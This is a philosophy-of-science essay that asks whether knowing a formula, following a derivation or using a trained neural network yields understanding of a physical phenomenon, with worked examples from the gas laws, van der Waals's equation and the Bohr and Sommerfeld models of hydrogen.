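# Does Understanding a Formula Mean Understanding the Phenomenon? Derivations, Results and Machine Learning

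## What a formula, a derivation and a trained model each tell us

Scientific understanding is a person's grasp of how or why something in nature behaves as it does. Scientists commonly name it as a goal of their work, but philosophers disagree about what it consists of, and many of them ignored the subject for much of the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) places its return to the centre of epistemology, the study of knowledge, at the end of that century. People have always been able to use a formula correctly without knowing why it holds. The dispute now has a practical side because a neural network, a computer model whose internal numbers a program adjusts to match data, can predict a physical system without anyone being able to say how it arrives at its answers. Philosophers and scientists disagree about how much people who use a formula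 or network in this way understand about the system itself.

### One gas, three descriptions

The pressure of a gas in a closed container makes a convenient example. The phenomenon, meaning the thing in the world to be understood, is the way that pressure changes with the size of the container, the temperature and the amount of gas. The simplest formula for it is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

P is the pressure, V is the volume of the container, and n is the amount of gas in moles (a mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules). T is the temperature in kelvin, measured from absolute zero. R is a constant that is the same for every gas and equals 0.0831 when the pressure is in bar and the volume in litres. One mole of carbon dioxide, about 44 grams, in a half-litre container at 300 K (27 °C) should then have a pressure of 0.0831 × 300 / 0.5, or about 50 bar, which is roughly fifty times atmospheric pressure.

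The law works well for thin, warm gases and badly for crowded ones. OpenStax's *Non-Ideal Gas Behavior*, a chapter of a chemistry textbook, puts the failure down to two facts that the law ignores: molecules take up room, and they attract each other. The equation that the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals derived in 1873, from a picture of molecules with size and mutual attraction, has a term for each:

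(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant b stands for the size of the molecules of a particular gas, so V − nb is roughly the room left for them to move in. The constant a stands for the strength of their attraction, which lowers the pressure on the walls. For carbon dioxide, OpenStax lists b as 0.0427 litres per mole and a as 3.59 litres squared times atmospheres per mole squared. In the half-litre container the molecules have 0.457 litres to move in, which by itself would raise the pressure to 54.5 bar. Attraction lowers it by about 14.5 bar, to 40 bar, which is a fifth below the ideal figure. When the same mole fills 25 litres, the ideal formula gives 0.998 bar and the corrected one gives 0.994 bar, because both corrections are very small at that volume.

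Van der Waals's equation comes from a derivation, a chain of reasoning that leads from assumptions to a formula. The derivation settles the form of the equation but not the values of a and b, which chemists work out from measurements on each gas. Its modern successors combine reasoning and measurement in the same way. As Zhu and Müller (2020) point out in *Generating a Machine-learned Equation of State for Fluid Properties*, the researchers who develop them start from a simplified picture of a molecule, derive a formula and then tune its constants to data.

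A neural network trained on gas measurements, like the hypothetical one in the essay *If Van der Waals was a neural network*, is not based on a picture of molecules. It predicts the pressure from the volume, the temperature, the amount and the name of the gas, without using R, a or b. With enough good measurements, it might well come closer to the true pressure in the half-litre container than van der Waals's equation does. But it gives the user only that pressure. Someone with the equation can also set a to zero to see what the pressure would be if the molecules did not attract each other, which the network's user can't do because the network has no a.

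### What training does

A network is itself a very long formula. In the plain kind that Zhu and Müller describe, the inputs pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds further adjustable numbers and applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as the hyperbolic tangent, to the results. A small network for carbon dioxide alone, with three inputs and two layers of fifty units, has 2,801 adjustable numbers, compared with two in van der Waals's equation.

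Training sets those numbers. A program starts them at random values, feeds in the conditions of some measurements and compares the network's outputs with the measured pressures. It averages the squared differences, then shifts each adjustable number slightly in the direction that reduces the average. It repeats these steps many times. Nothing in the procedure refers to molecules. The result is a fitted formula, a function whose adjustable numbers match a set of data.

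Engineers fitted long formulas to gases well before they used neural networks for it. The standard formula for carbon dioxide, from 1996, has 42 terms. *New Reference Equation of State for Carbon Dioxide* (Harvey and Lemmon, 2022) calls it highly accurate in the region it was designed for. At temperatures below that region, it starts to behave in physically impossible ways, and above about 800 K it becomes less certain because there are few measurements. Fitted formulas usually follow this pattern, because measurements constrain them between data points but not beyond the last one.

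Harvey and Lemmon's replacement formula has 24 terms. For hot gas, where reliable measurements are scarce, they used values calculated from molecular theory. *Alternative Fundamental Equation of State for Fluid Carbon Dioxide* (Lemmon, Harvey and Hellmann, 2026) describes a version that is valid up to 2000 K. It performs much like the old formula at most conditions, so theory helped mainly outside the well-measured range.

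Networks have the same trouble with thin data. Zhu and Müller note that measurements cluster where experiments are easy, such as near room temperature. They therefore trained their networks on values generated from an existing equation, which let them cover every region evenly and know the right answer everywhere. Their study can show how well a network replaces an existing equation, but it did not test whether a network can learn the behaviour of gases from measurements.

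A network's predictions away from its data depend on its inductive bias, a learner's tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another. Suppose someone seals helium in a rigid flask and records pressures of 1 bar at 100 K, 2 bar at 200 K and 3 bar at 300 K. Write t for the temperature in hundreds of kelvin. The straight line P = t goes through all three points. So does the curve P = t + (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), because the added product is zero at each of them. At 250 K the line gives 2.5 bar and the curve about 2.1. At 400 K they give 4 bar and 10 bar, and at absolute zero the curve gives minus 6 bar, which is impossible for a gas. Both fit the measurements exactly, so if a learner produces the line rather than the curve, the reason is its inductive bias.

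Sometimes the user states the bias explicitly. In Gaussian process regression, which Zhu and Müller also tried, a function called the kernel fixes in advance how smooth the fitted curve will be. A network's bias is spread over choices such as the number of layers, the bending curve and the method of adjustment, and is harder to identify. Researchers can also build physics into a model. *Development of thermodynamically consistent machine-learning equations of state* reports a network that was constrained to obey the general laws of thermodynamics while it learned from simulations of a model fluid. The network matched the best conventional equation for that fluid and also gave the conditions under which liquid and vapour coexist, although it had not been trained on them.

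### Knowing that, knowing why, and understanding a subject

A formula can give the right answer even when its user is wrong about why it works. OpenStax sets an exercise about 21.3 grams of nitrogen in a 560-millilitre flask at 145 °C. The ideal gas law and van der Waals's equation both give a pressure of about 47 bar, less than a tenth of a percent apart, because two effects nearly cancel. The size of the molecules adds about 2.6 bar, and their attraction removes about as much. A student who tested only the ideal law on this flask would find it very accurate, and might wrongly conclude that nitrogen molecules have negligible size and do not attract each other. A student who knew about the cancellation would understand why the law works here and would expect it to be less accurate in a colder or more crowded flask.

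Philosophers disagree about how much "knowing why" requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Bradford Skow in which a person knows that litmus paper turned red because someone dipped it in acid, but doesn't understand why it turned red because they have no idea how acid does this. Stephen Grimm replies that such a strict standard would rule out most everyday understanding. On his view, a cook who knows that her eyes are watering because she is chopping onions understands why, even if she knows no chemistry. A middle position is that the cook understands a little. That seems sensible for gases too, since a student who has heard that "the molecules attract" has a correct reason but cannot yet do much with it. Alison Hills would also require the ability to draw further conclusions from the connection between the reason and the fact before calling it understanding.

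Understanding a whole subject is broader still. It covers many facts and how they depend on one another, and people show it by handling unfamiliar cases. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of a new one and predict how changing one part will affect the rest. Someone who understands gases in this way could connect the pressure in the flask with the reason a gas condenses when it cools, or with the temperatures at which the simple law is safe to use. Nobody gets this understanding from a single formula, with or without its derivation, so it would be odd to demand it from a single network.

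### Understanding a model and understanding with one

A street map of Manhattan helps a visitor understand how the streets are laid out. Studying the map itself, including its colours, typefaces and scale, would be a different project. The philosopher John Greco separates the vehicle of understanding, here the map, from its object, the streets. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009), in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, make a similar distinction in science between understanding phenomena and understanding the theories or models that scientists use to represent them. They add that scientists often need to understand the model to understand the phenomenon.

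A person can understand a trained network or the phenomenon it models without understanding the other. The engineer who built the gas network may know its layers, its training method and the value of every weight, but almost nothing about carbon dioxide. A chemist may know nothing about the weights and still use the network to trace how the pressure rises as the container shrinks. Neither can follow how the 2,801 numbers together produce 40 bar and not 50. This is called opacity, and it remains even though anyone with the network can read all the numbers. The comparison with a map is also limited, because a map shows many streets at once, while the network gives one pressure at a time and the chemist has to assemble the pattern from many answers.

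### The feeling of understanding

A person who has followed van der Waals's picture of jostling molecules will probably feel more comfortable with his equation than with a trained model's weights. That feeling proves little, because a poor explanation can satisfy a questioner as fully as a good one, as conspiracy theories often do. This worried Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation dominated the philosophy of science until the 1970s. He therefore distinguished understanding as a feeling of familiarity, which he thought irrelevant to science, from theoretical understanding, which consists in showing that a phenomenon is a special case of a general regularity.

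Hempel and many who followed him took the worry as a reason to be wary of the whole notion of understanding. The Dutch philosopher Henk de Regt instead argues that a person can have the feeling of understanding without understanding, and can understand without the feeling. Van Camp (2013), in *Explaining understanding (or understanding explanation)*, draws on his own childhood for an example of each. He was once sure he understood how presents came to be under the Christmas tree, but he was wrong, because he believed Santa Claus brought them. When he learned the truth, he felt a sudden insight. That feeling has long since faded, but he still understands where the presents came from.

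Experiments by Frank Keil and his co-workers give this worry some support. They found that ordinary people routinely overestimate how deeply they understand things, such as how a helicopter gets its lift or how the pedals drive a bicycle, and that their explanations are often badly wrong. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, argues that scientists should take seriously the possibility that they suffer from the same illusion. Peter Lipton nevertheless thought that the feeling of understanding can guide scientists towards better explanations, and Grimm holds that it is reliable to the extent that a person's background beliefs are accurate. On Grimm's account, an expert on gases has some reason to trust the feeling, and a beginner has less. Lacking the feeling is not conclusive either, and people who are uneasy about a network they use may still have learned something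 about gases.

Tests of what people can do are a better guide. In an interview on the Brain Inspired podcast, *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (2025), de Regt described work towards a common benchmark of understanding for humans and machines. It would include counterfactual questions, which ask what would happen if some condition were different. But he was hesitant to say that a machine that answered them well had real understanding.

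### Four views

The disagreement about formulas and networks is between four views of what understanding a phenomenon requires. On the derivation view, a person must grasp a correct explanation of the phenomenon, typically in the form of a derivation, so being able to calculate 40 bar is not enough. On the use view, understanding is the ability to reason and act with a theory or another representation, for instance by seeing roughly how a smaller container will change the pressure before calculating it. On the prediction view, accurate prediction is what matters, and talk of "understanding" adds little to it. On the evidence view, a model gives understanding to the extent that evidence connects it to the phenomenon, even if nobody can follow how the model works.

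## The view that understanding requires a derivation or explanation

Anyone who holds the derivation view has to say what an explanation is, and what it takes to grasp one.

### Hempel's account of explanation

Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) contains the fullest statement of his account. He argued that to explain an event is to deduce it from particular facts and general laws. The premises must be true, and the conclusion must not follow without the laws. He took an example from the philosopher John Dewey, who was washing up and set hot tumblers upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles swelled out from under the rims, stopped, and then shrank back inside. The particular facts are that the glasses were hot, that they had trapped cool air, and that soapy water sealed the gap between rim and plate. The laws concern heat flow and the expansion of gases. It follows that the trapped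 air warmed and pushed the soap film outwards, then contracted as the glass cooled. For Hempel, an explanation lets people understand why something happened by showing that it was to be expected.

Only some true generalisations count as laws. Hempel imagined a school board whose members in 1964 all happened to be bald. That fact does not explain why any one of them is bald, and it gives no reason to think that a new member would lose his hair. The law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure, however, supports claims about cases that never occurred, such as what an unheated cylinder of oxygen would have done over a flame. Hempel admitted that he could not fully define the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, no later definition has won general acceptance.

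Scientists also explain laws by deducing them from broader ones. Under Galileo's law, a falling body has a constant acceleration. Newton's theory implies that the acceleration increases very slightly as the body nears the ground, so strictly the two conflict. But the theory also implies that Galileo's law is almost exactly right for short drops, which is why tests on short drops confirmed it. Hempel thought that this deepens understanding because it shows where the old law works and why it passed its tests. Van der Waals's equation does the same for the ideal gas law, since the two nearly agree when a mole of gas occupies 25 litres.

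Hempel's conditions are fairly easy to meet. A student who puts the volume, temperature and amount of gas into the ideal gas law and gets 50 bar has deduced the pressure from a law and some particular facts. If the law were exactly true, this would be a full explanation on Hempel's account, even though it doesn't mention molecules. A trained network's formula might also qualify if it held for every sample of the gas. Hempel's account is therefore a poor way to separate people who understand the pressure from people who can only calculate it.

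### The flagpole and its shadow

Suppose that a flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow is 10 / tan 30°, or 17.3 metres long. That deduction explains the length of the shadow. But someone can also use the same law and angle to deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length. Both deductions meet Hempel's conditions, yet hardly anyone would accept that the shadow explains the height of the pole. The usual reason given, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, is that the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse.

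The gas laws can be used in reverse just as easily. Given a pressure of 50 bar, a volume of half a litre and one mole of gas, the ideal gas law gives a temperature of 300 K. But if the container has been standing in a warm room, the room's warmth, not the pressure, explains the temperature.

Hempel had noticed the problem himself. A pendulum one metre long takes two seconds to swing there and back, and most people would say that the length explains the time rather than the other way round. Perhaps they say so because anyone can control the time by altering the length. Hempel doubted this reason because anyone can also alter the time at will, by altering the length. He assumed that the pendulum stays in one place, but moving it shows that the time depends on the length and not the reverse. On the Moon, where gravity is weaker, the same pendulum would take almost five seconds, though its length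 would still be one metre.

Some philosophers rejected the deductive account of explanation altogether. Michael Scriven pointed out that a man can explain a spilled inkwell by saying that his knee hit the desk, without citing any law. Hempel replied that anyone who says the knock caused the spill implicitly claims that a law connects knocks of that kind with spills. Whoever is right about the inkwell, explaining a pressure of 40 bar is different, because nobody could get from facts about molecules to that number without a calculation.

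The philosopher Michael Strevens keeps the deduction but requires it to mirror part of the causal process that produced the event, according to a review of his book *Depth* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. A derivation of the shadow from the pole follows the sunlight as the pole blocks some of it, while a derivation of the pole from the shadow follows no process. In *Depth*, Strevens also wants an explanation to leave out causal details that make no difference to whether the phenomenon occurs. "Mirroring" is a metaphor, and people need some idea of what causes what before they can apply it. Still, the requirement distinguishes the two flagpole cases and shows what the student with the ideal gas law lacks. Her calculation relates pressure, volume and temperature at one moment but does not trace how any of them comes about.

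### What it takes to grasp an explanation

Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, argues that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing each part of it. A person might know Newton's laws, and know from a reliable teacher that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but still not understand why the planets move as Kepler found, because they don't know how the entailment works. Similarly, a mathematician who hears that an AI system has proved a theorem does not understand why the theorem is true until she has followed the proof. Strevens does not require people to be able to construct the explanation themselves. Many people understand the tides but could never have worked them out from the law of gravity.

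In 2013 Strevens left grasping unexplained. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024), he proposes that to grasp a property is to be able to recognise instances of it. In one of his examples, a student is learning why a block slides down a frictionless slope although gravity pulls it straight down. The slope also pushes on the block at right angles to its surface, and the two forces add up to one that points along the slope. The student can memorise where to draw the arrow for the slope's push and get every question about slopes right. Her belief is true and well founded, so she has knowledge, but in an unfamiliar set-up she leaves the arrow out or puts it in the wrong place. On Strevens's account she has a little grasp of this kind of force, and she gains more as she becomes able to find it accurately in a wider range of cases.

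People can learn to recognise things by rote without understanding them, which is a problem for this idea. In the decades after the Second World War, physics laboratories hired people to search photographs of particle tracks for the patterns that protons leave. Some became very good at it with almost no idea what a proton is. Strevens replies that they depended on the physicists to make the photographs, and that only recognition without such help counts. He also imagines someone who learns that the made-up word "thrime" stands for a property that the numbers 17, 19, 23 and 29 have. This person can pick out every thrime without knowing that the word means a prime between 15 and 30. Strevens therefore adds that whatever enables a person to think about the property must also be what enables them to recognise it. The thrime-spotter doesn't meet this condition, because they use the word to think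 about the property but a list of numbers to recognise it.

For gases, the account distinguishes between two people who can both calculate 40 bar. One knows the constant a only as a number from a table, while the other can tell where molecular attraction is at work, for instance when a gas condenses, even in problems that don't mention a. Strevens also allows people to use instruments they do not understand. Someone who knows no optics can point a microscope at small things of known structure, find that it magnifies them, and then use it to recognise bacteria. By the same reasoning, a chemist might use an opaque network to detect some property of a gas and so grasp that property better, but she would still need an explanation that includes the property.

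In *Understanding in Science and Philosophy*, Michaela McSweeney accepts that grasping goes beyond knowing, but treats grasping and knowing the explanation as separate aims of inquiry that can conflict. For example, some interpretations of quantum mechanics describe a space with so many dimensions that human beings may be unable to picture it, even if the description is correct. Strevens can answer that grasp in his sense doesn't require a picture. A skilled physicist recognises characteristic quantum states far more reliably than a beginner, and on his account this is enough to give her a better grasp of them.

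Peter Lipton went further and argued that people can understand without an explanation. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one, on the assumption that heavier things fall faster. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is also heavier than either stone, so it should fall faster. Lipton thought that a person who sees this contradiction understands why acceleration does not depend on mass, even though the argument gives no cause. Strevens replies that the argument relies on the physical intuition that a piece of rope makes no difference to how things fall. If that intuition is part of the true explanation, the person has grasped a piece of the explanation without being able to state it. If it isn't, the person only feels that they understand. This reply preserves the view that understanding requires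 an explanation, but it makes the view harder to test because it allows people to hold explanations they cannot put into words.

### How van der Waals derived his two terms

Van der Waals's own accounts do not support the claim, sometimes made, that he fitted a formula to measurements. In *La continuité des états gazeux et liquide*, the French translation of his 1873 thesis, he traces the work to a puzzle in Laplace's theory of capillarity, the rise of liquids in narrow tubes. The theory includes the inward pressure that a liquid's molecules produce by attracting each other. This pressure is millions of times larger than the other quantities in the theory, but it drops out of the final equations. Van der Waals thought it impossible to find its value by experiment, so he turned to theory. In his Nobel lecture, *The equation of state for gases and liquids* (1910), he names another starting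 point, an 1857 treatise in which the German physicist Rudolf Clausius derived Boyle's law from moving molecules. He used measurements later, when he worked out values of b from Thomas Andrews's experiments on carbon dioxide.

The reasoning begins with Clausius's picture of a gas as many moving points, whose impacts on the walls produce the pressure. If the volume halves, the points strike each patch of wall twice as often and the pressure doubles, which is Boyle's law. Including the effect of temperature on their speed gives P = nRT/V.

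Real molecules have size, so they have less room than V. Van der Waals expected to subtract just the volume of the molecules and was surprised to find that he had to subtract four times as much. The reason is geometrical. If molecules are hard balls, the centres of two of them can come no closer than one diameter. Each ball therefore keeps the other's centre out of a sphere with twice its own radius and eight times its own volume. Two molecules share each such sphere, which leaves four molecular volumes for each. With nb for the total, the pressure becomes:

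P = nRT / (V − nb)

Molecules also attract each other. In his opening chapter van der Waals gave evidence against the rival idea that they repel: a gas that expands without pushing against anything cools slightly, whereas repulsion would speed the molecules up and warm it. In the middle of the gas the attractions on a molecule come from all sides and cancel out. Near a wall there are molecules only on the inner side, so they pull it back and it strikes less hard. The strength of that pull is proportional to the number of molecules per litre, n/V. The number of molecules arriving at the wall is also proportional to n/V. Attraction therefore lowers the pressure by an amount proportional to (n/V)²:

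P = nRT / (V − nb) − an²/V²

Moving the last term to the left and multiplying by V − nb gives the equation in its usual form.

A person who has followed these steps knows what b is and can use it to calculate the size of a molecule, which they could not do with an adjustable number in a network. For carbon dioxide, b is 0.0427 litres per mole. Dividing a quarter of that volume by the 6 × 10²³ molecules in a mole gives the volume of a ball about 0.32 nanometres across, which is close to the size that other methods give.

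The derivation also shows which correction matters when. If the gas is fairly thin, the equation reduces to:

PV/nRT ≈ 1 + (n/V)(b − a/RT)

The pressure is below the ideal value when a/RT is larger than b, because attraction between the molecules then has more effect than their size, and above it when a/RT is smaller. The two effects cancel at the temperature a/Rb, which is about 433 K for nitrogen with the usual constants. The nitrogen flask in the textbook exercise was at 418 K, which is why the ideal law seemed so accurate there. For hydrogen, whose molecules attract each other only weakly, the two effects cancel at about 112 K.

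These temperatures explain an old puzzle, which the French physicist Émile Sarrau describes in his preface to van der Waals's thesis. In 1847 Henri Victor Regnault found that, at moderate pressures, every gas he studied except hydrogen was easier to compress than the ideal law implies. Three years later Johann Natterer found that at two or three thousand atmospheres all of them were harder to compress. On van der Waals's equation, the effect of molecular size outweighs that of attraction in every gas under extreme pressure, because V approaches nb. Hydrogen is an exception at moderate pressure only because room temperature is far above its crossover temperature of 112 K. Below that temperature it should also be easier to compress than the ideal law implies, and the other gases should be harder to compress above their own crossover temperatures. A formula fitted to nitrogen data would also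 give a crossover temperature for nitrogen, probably one closer to the measured value of about 327 K than van der Waals's 433 K. But it would give no reason to expect a crossover in hydrogen, at temperatures where nobody had yet taken measurements.

Finally, the derivation shows where the equation should fail. The factor of four assumes that the spheres around the molecules do not overlap. In a dense gas they do, so b should shrink. Van der Waals said that it falls to about half, and that he had never expected the equation to match experiment with a and b held constant. With constant a and b, the equation implies that PV/nRT is exactly 3/8, or 0.375, at the critical point, where the difference between gas and liquid disappears. Sydney Young's measurements gave about 0.27. Van der Waals attributed the gap to the shrinking of b, which makes the true volume at that point about 2.1 times b instead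 of 3 times. Letting b vary still left a mismatch at lower temperatures, and by 1910 he thought that molecules must also gather in clusters. He had spent almost forty years looking for the faults in his equation, and he could use the derivation to identify which assumptions to suspect.

### Balmer's formula and Bohr's derivation

The spectrum of hydrogen allows a cleaner comparison, because one man fitted the formula and another derived it 28 years later. Hot hydrogen gives off light at only a few sharp wavelengths, which appear as lines in its spectrum. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the four lines he knew from published measurements:

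λ = 364.56 × k² / (k² − 4)

The wavelength λ is in nanometres and k is a whole number from 3 upwards. For the red line, k = 3 gives 364.56 × 9/5, or 656.2 nanometres, and the measured value agreed to within a few thousandths of a nanometre. The formula also worked for lines that Balmer had not used to find it. It is a phenomenological law, which means that it describes a regularity but not its cause. Balmer could not explain why it held for hydrogen, and he chose 364.56 because it fitted.

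Physicists later rewrote the formula as 1/λ = R_H(1/2² − 1/k²), where R_H is a constant equal to 4/364.56, unrelated to the gas constant. In 1913 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr derived it. He assumed that electrical attraction holds hydrogen's single electron in a circular orbit around the nucleus, and he allowed only orbits in which the electron's mass times its speed times the radius is a whole multiple of h/2π, where h is Planck's constant. This restricts the electron to energy levels proportional to −1/k². When the electron drops to a lower level, the atom emits light whose frequency is the lost energy divided by h. Drops to the second-lowest level produce Balmer's lines.

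Bohr knew Balmer's formula when he chose his rule for the circular orbits, so recovering its shape was not very surprising. The constant was better evidence because in his derivation it depends only on the mass and charge of the electron, the speed of light and Planck's constant, all of which physicists had measured in other experiments. Expressed as a frequency, the constant came to 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second, compared with 3.29 × 10¹⁵ from the spectrum. Uncertainty in the measured quantities could account for the difference.

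Bohr then used the derivation to correct a mistake that the formula had led physicists to make. In 1896 Edward Pickering had found unfamiliar lines in the light of a star, and in 1912 Alfred Fowler produced related ones in a tube that contained hydrogen and helium. Physicists assigned them to hydrogen, because a formula like Balmer's fits them if it can include halves such as 1.5. One line near 469 nanometres fits 1/λ = R_H(1/1.5² − 1/2²). Bohr's derivation allowed only whole numbers. But a helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons is like a hydrogen atom with twice the charge on its nucleus, and doubling the charge multiplies the constant by four. The same line then fits 4R_H(1/3² − 1/4²), which equals the earlier expression. Bohr concluded that the lines came from ionised helium. E. J. Evans soon found the 469-nanometre line in a tube of helium that showed none of hydrogen's ordinary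 lines.

Fowler objected that the measurements made the ratio of the two constants 4.0016 and not 4, and they were precise enough for the difference to matter. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed. In fact the electron and the nucleus both circle their common centre of mass, which lowers the constant slightly, and by less for a heavier nucleus. A hydrogen nucleus has 1,836 times the mass of an electron and a helium nucleus about 7,294 times, so the ratio should be:

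4 × (1 + 1/1836) / (1 + 1/7294) = 4.0016

Bohr could calculate the helium ratio, 4.0016, because he knew what the constant depended on, whereas someone who had only the fitted formulas could have recorded the ratio as one more adjustable number. This is the best historical evidence for the derivation view, although Bohr's derivation was partly wrong, since electrons do not travel in circles around the nucleus. Later quantum mechanics kept the parts he needed for the ratio: the electrical attraction, the discrete energy levels and the motion of the nucleus.

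### A right formula from a wrong derivation

The next step in the same research is much harder to reconcile with the view. Under high magnification, hydrogen's red line is two lines about 0.016 nanometres apart. In 1916 the German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld extended Bohr's model to explain such splitting, known as fine structure. He allowed the electron to move in ellipses as well as circles. On a long, thin ellipse, the electron passes close to the nucleus at high speed, which makes the effects of relativity larger. Orbits that would otherwise have the same energy therefore differ slightly in energy, and the lines split. Sommerfeld's formula gave the right splitting for hydrogen and agreed with Friedrich Paschen's measurements on ionised helium, where the splitting of the energies is sixteen times as large.

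The derivation nevertheless left out electron spin, a built-in angular momentum that makes electrons act like tiny magnets and that nobody proposed until 1925. In 1928 physicists derived the energies again from Paul Dirac's new equation for the electron, which includes spin, and obtained Sommerfeld's formula. His two mistakes, using orbits instead of quantum mechanics and omitting spin, had cancelled out, much as size and attraction do in the nitrogen flask. Correcting only the first makes the result worse, giving a splitting of hydrogen's second energy level that is 8/3 of the true value.

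Sommerfeld had an accurate formula, a valid deduction and a causal story, and he could follow every step. If this is enough for understanding, then people can understand a phenomenon through a false account of it. Strevens has a reply, developed for the case of creationists who believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. Their story may be consistent, and they may follow it perfectly, but they do not understand how the canyon formed, because the story is false. Strevens grants them understanding only in a narrow sense that depends on what goes on in a person's head and not on the facts. By this standard, Sommerfeld understood fine structure in the narrow sense, but only partly in the ordinary sense, since his account was false but relativity does shift the energies.

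This reply seems to rule out too much. Scientists often explain things with models they know to be false, such as a gas of molecules without size, and the derivation view should allow such explanations. Strevens answers that these idealisations have to be interpreted before anyone can judge them. A physicist who explains Boyle's law by setting the forces between distant molecules to zero is claiming that those forces make no difference to whether the law roughly holds. That claim is true for a thin gas, so the explanation is correct. Sommerfeld's explanation fails the same test because his spinless electron, interpreted this way, amounts to the false claim that spin makes no difference to the splitting.

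A defender can add that the formula was never the only test of understanding. A magnetic field splits many spectral lines into patterns that orbits alone cannot produce, and spin accounts for them. Sommerfeld's picture would have given the wrong patterns, even though his formula worked well for hydrogen without a field. Physicists had known about the patterns since the 1890s and could not explain them, which suggested that something was missing. But the fine-structure measurements did not show that the fault lay in Sommerfeld's derivation, and before 1925 nobody could have told him that he had left out spin.

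## The view that understanding is the ability to use a theory

Sommerfeld's theory left out spin, but a physicist who had mastered it could see, before calculating anything, that a more strongly charged nucleus should widen the splitting because it makes the electron move faster. On the use view, understanding consists of abilities like this, and the theory behind them can be false. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, argues that understanding is a skill rather than a kind of knowledge, and that a theory must be intelligible to provide it but need not be true. In his interview with Brain Inspired, he said that even phlogiston, a non-existent substance that burning things supposedly gave off, helped eighteenth-century chemists understand burning, although the later oxygen theory did so better.

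### Seeing what follows without calculating

De Regt and Dieks (2003) give the best-known version of the view in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*. Their criterion is that a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation.

Their example is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules, and they take the reasoning from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. Heating a gas in a closed container makes its molecules move faster on average. Faster molecules hit the walls more often and harder, so the pressure rises. The same reasoning shows that squeezing the gas raises the pressure, as in Clausius's derivation of Boyle's law. Anyone who has followed the argument knows which way the pressure will go, and why, before solving any equation.

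The same picture makes the formula less surprising. Heating the gas from 300 K to 600 K multiplies the typical speed of its molecules by about 1.41, the square root of 2. The molecules then hit the walls 1.41 times as often and 1.41 times as hard, so the pressure doubles, in agreement with the ideal gas law.

Physicists had described understanding in much the same way. In his *Lectures on Physics*, Richard Feynman warned students against trying to learn physics by mastering its equations purely as mathematics. He reported Dirac's remark that he understood an equation if he could tell what its solutions would be like without solving it (passage reproduced on the blog *physics by seat of pants*, 2009). Feynman had already described understanding similarly in a 1947 letter to a colleague, Theodore Welton, quoted in Galison's *Feynman's War* (1998). He wrote that by understanding he meant "nothing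 deep or accurate", just seeing some of what follows from the equations without working them out in detail.

Van der Waals's equation is a good test case. Finding the volume of a gas from its pressure means solving a cubic equation. But the equation contains the term nRT/(V − nb), which grows without limit as V approaches nb, so we can see without solving anything that no pressure will squeeze the gas into a volume of nb.

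Dirac was talking about equations, and de Regt and Dieks about theories. De Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) connects understanding theories to understanding phenomena. According to Kareem Khalifa's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, de Regt holds that people understand a phenomenon scientifically if and only if there is an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself. De Regt therefore agrees with Strevens that understanding needs an explanation. They disagree about whether what the explanation implies about unobserved workings must be correct, and about how much depends on the skill of the person using it.

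Scientists have different skills, so a theory can be intelligible to one group and not to another. In the 1920s Erwin Schrödinger complained that Werner Heisenberg's quantum mechanics, which used tables of numbers called matrices, was unintelligible because nobody could picture what the atom was doing. De Regt treats pictures as a tool that helps many people use a theory but that others don't need. His criterion draws partly on Heisenberg, whose paper on the uncertainty relations contains a similar definition of understanding.

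### What a person who understands can do

Daniel Wilkenfeld's account does not require a theory. In *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), he argues that to understand something is to have a mental representation of it that one could alter in small ways, producing versions that help one draw conclusions about the thing or act on it. For example, someone who pictures a gas as moving points can give each point a size and conclude that the molecules have less room, so the pressure should be higher.

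The context determines how useful the altered versions have to be. Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, repeats Wilkenfeld's example of a person who understands the geography of Scotland by the standards of primary school teachers discussing an exam, but not by those of a committee hiring a professor.

Hills lists six abilities that go with understanding why something is so. Suppose that the pressure in a sealed flask rose because someone heated it. A person who understands why can follow an explanation of this and give one in her own words. She can conclude that the pressure rose if told about the heating, and give the heating as the reason if told that the pressure rose. The last two abilities are the same inferences in similar cases. She can predict how the pressure will change in a flask put in a freezer, and she can work out why an empty plastic bottle, sealed on a warm afternoon,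 has buckled inwards by the next morning. People who have memorised an expert's answer usually fail at these, which is why Hills thinks that understanding why takes more than knowing why.

### Why putting numbers into a formula is not enough

The student who gets 50 bar from the ideal gas law has few of the abilities on Hills's list, at most those that take her from the conditions to the pressure. To find the pressure at 310 K, she repeats the calculation. She can change only the numbers she puts in, so she has no way to ask what difference the size of the molecules would make.

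A student who knows a little algebra can still get some qualitative information from a formula. Without calculating anything, she can see that the pressure is proportional to the temperature when the volume is fixed, and therefore that heating raises the pressure. This nearly satisfies de Regt and Dieks's criterion. Lawler, in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, points out that the criterion commits de Regt to saying that people can gain understanding from a mere correlation, which she finds controversial. Zhao and Wang, in *Experiments and Phenomenological Laws in Scientific Understanding*, object by contrast that de Regt is too strict, because phenomenological laws and experiments can provide explanatory understanding without any theory.

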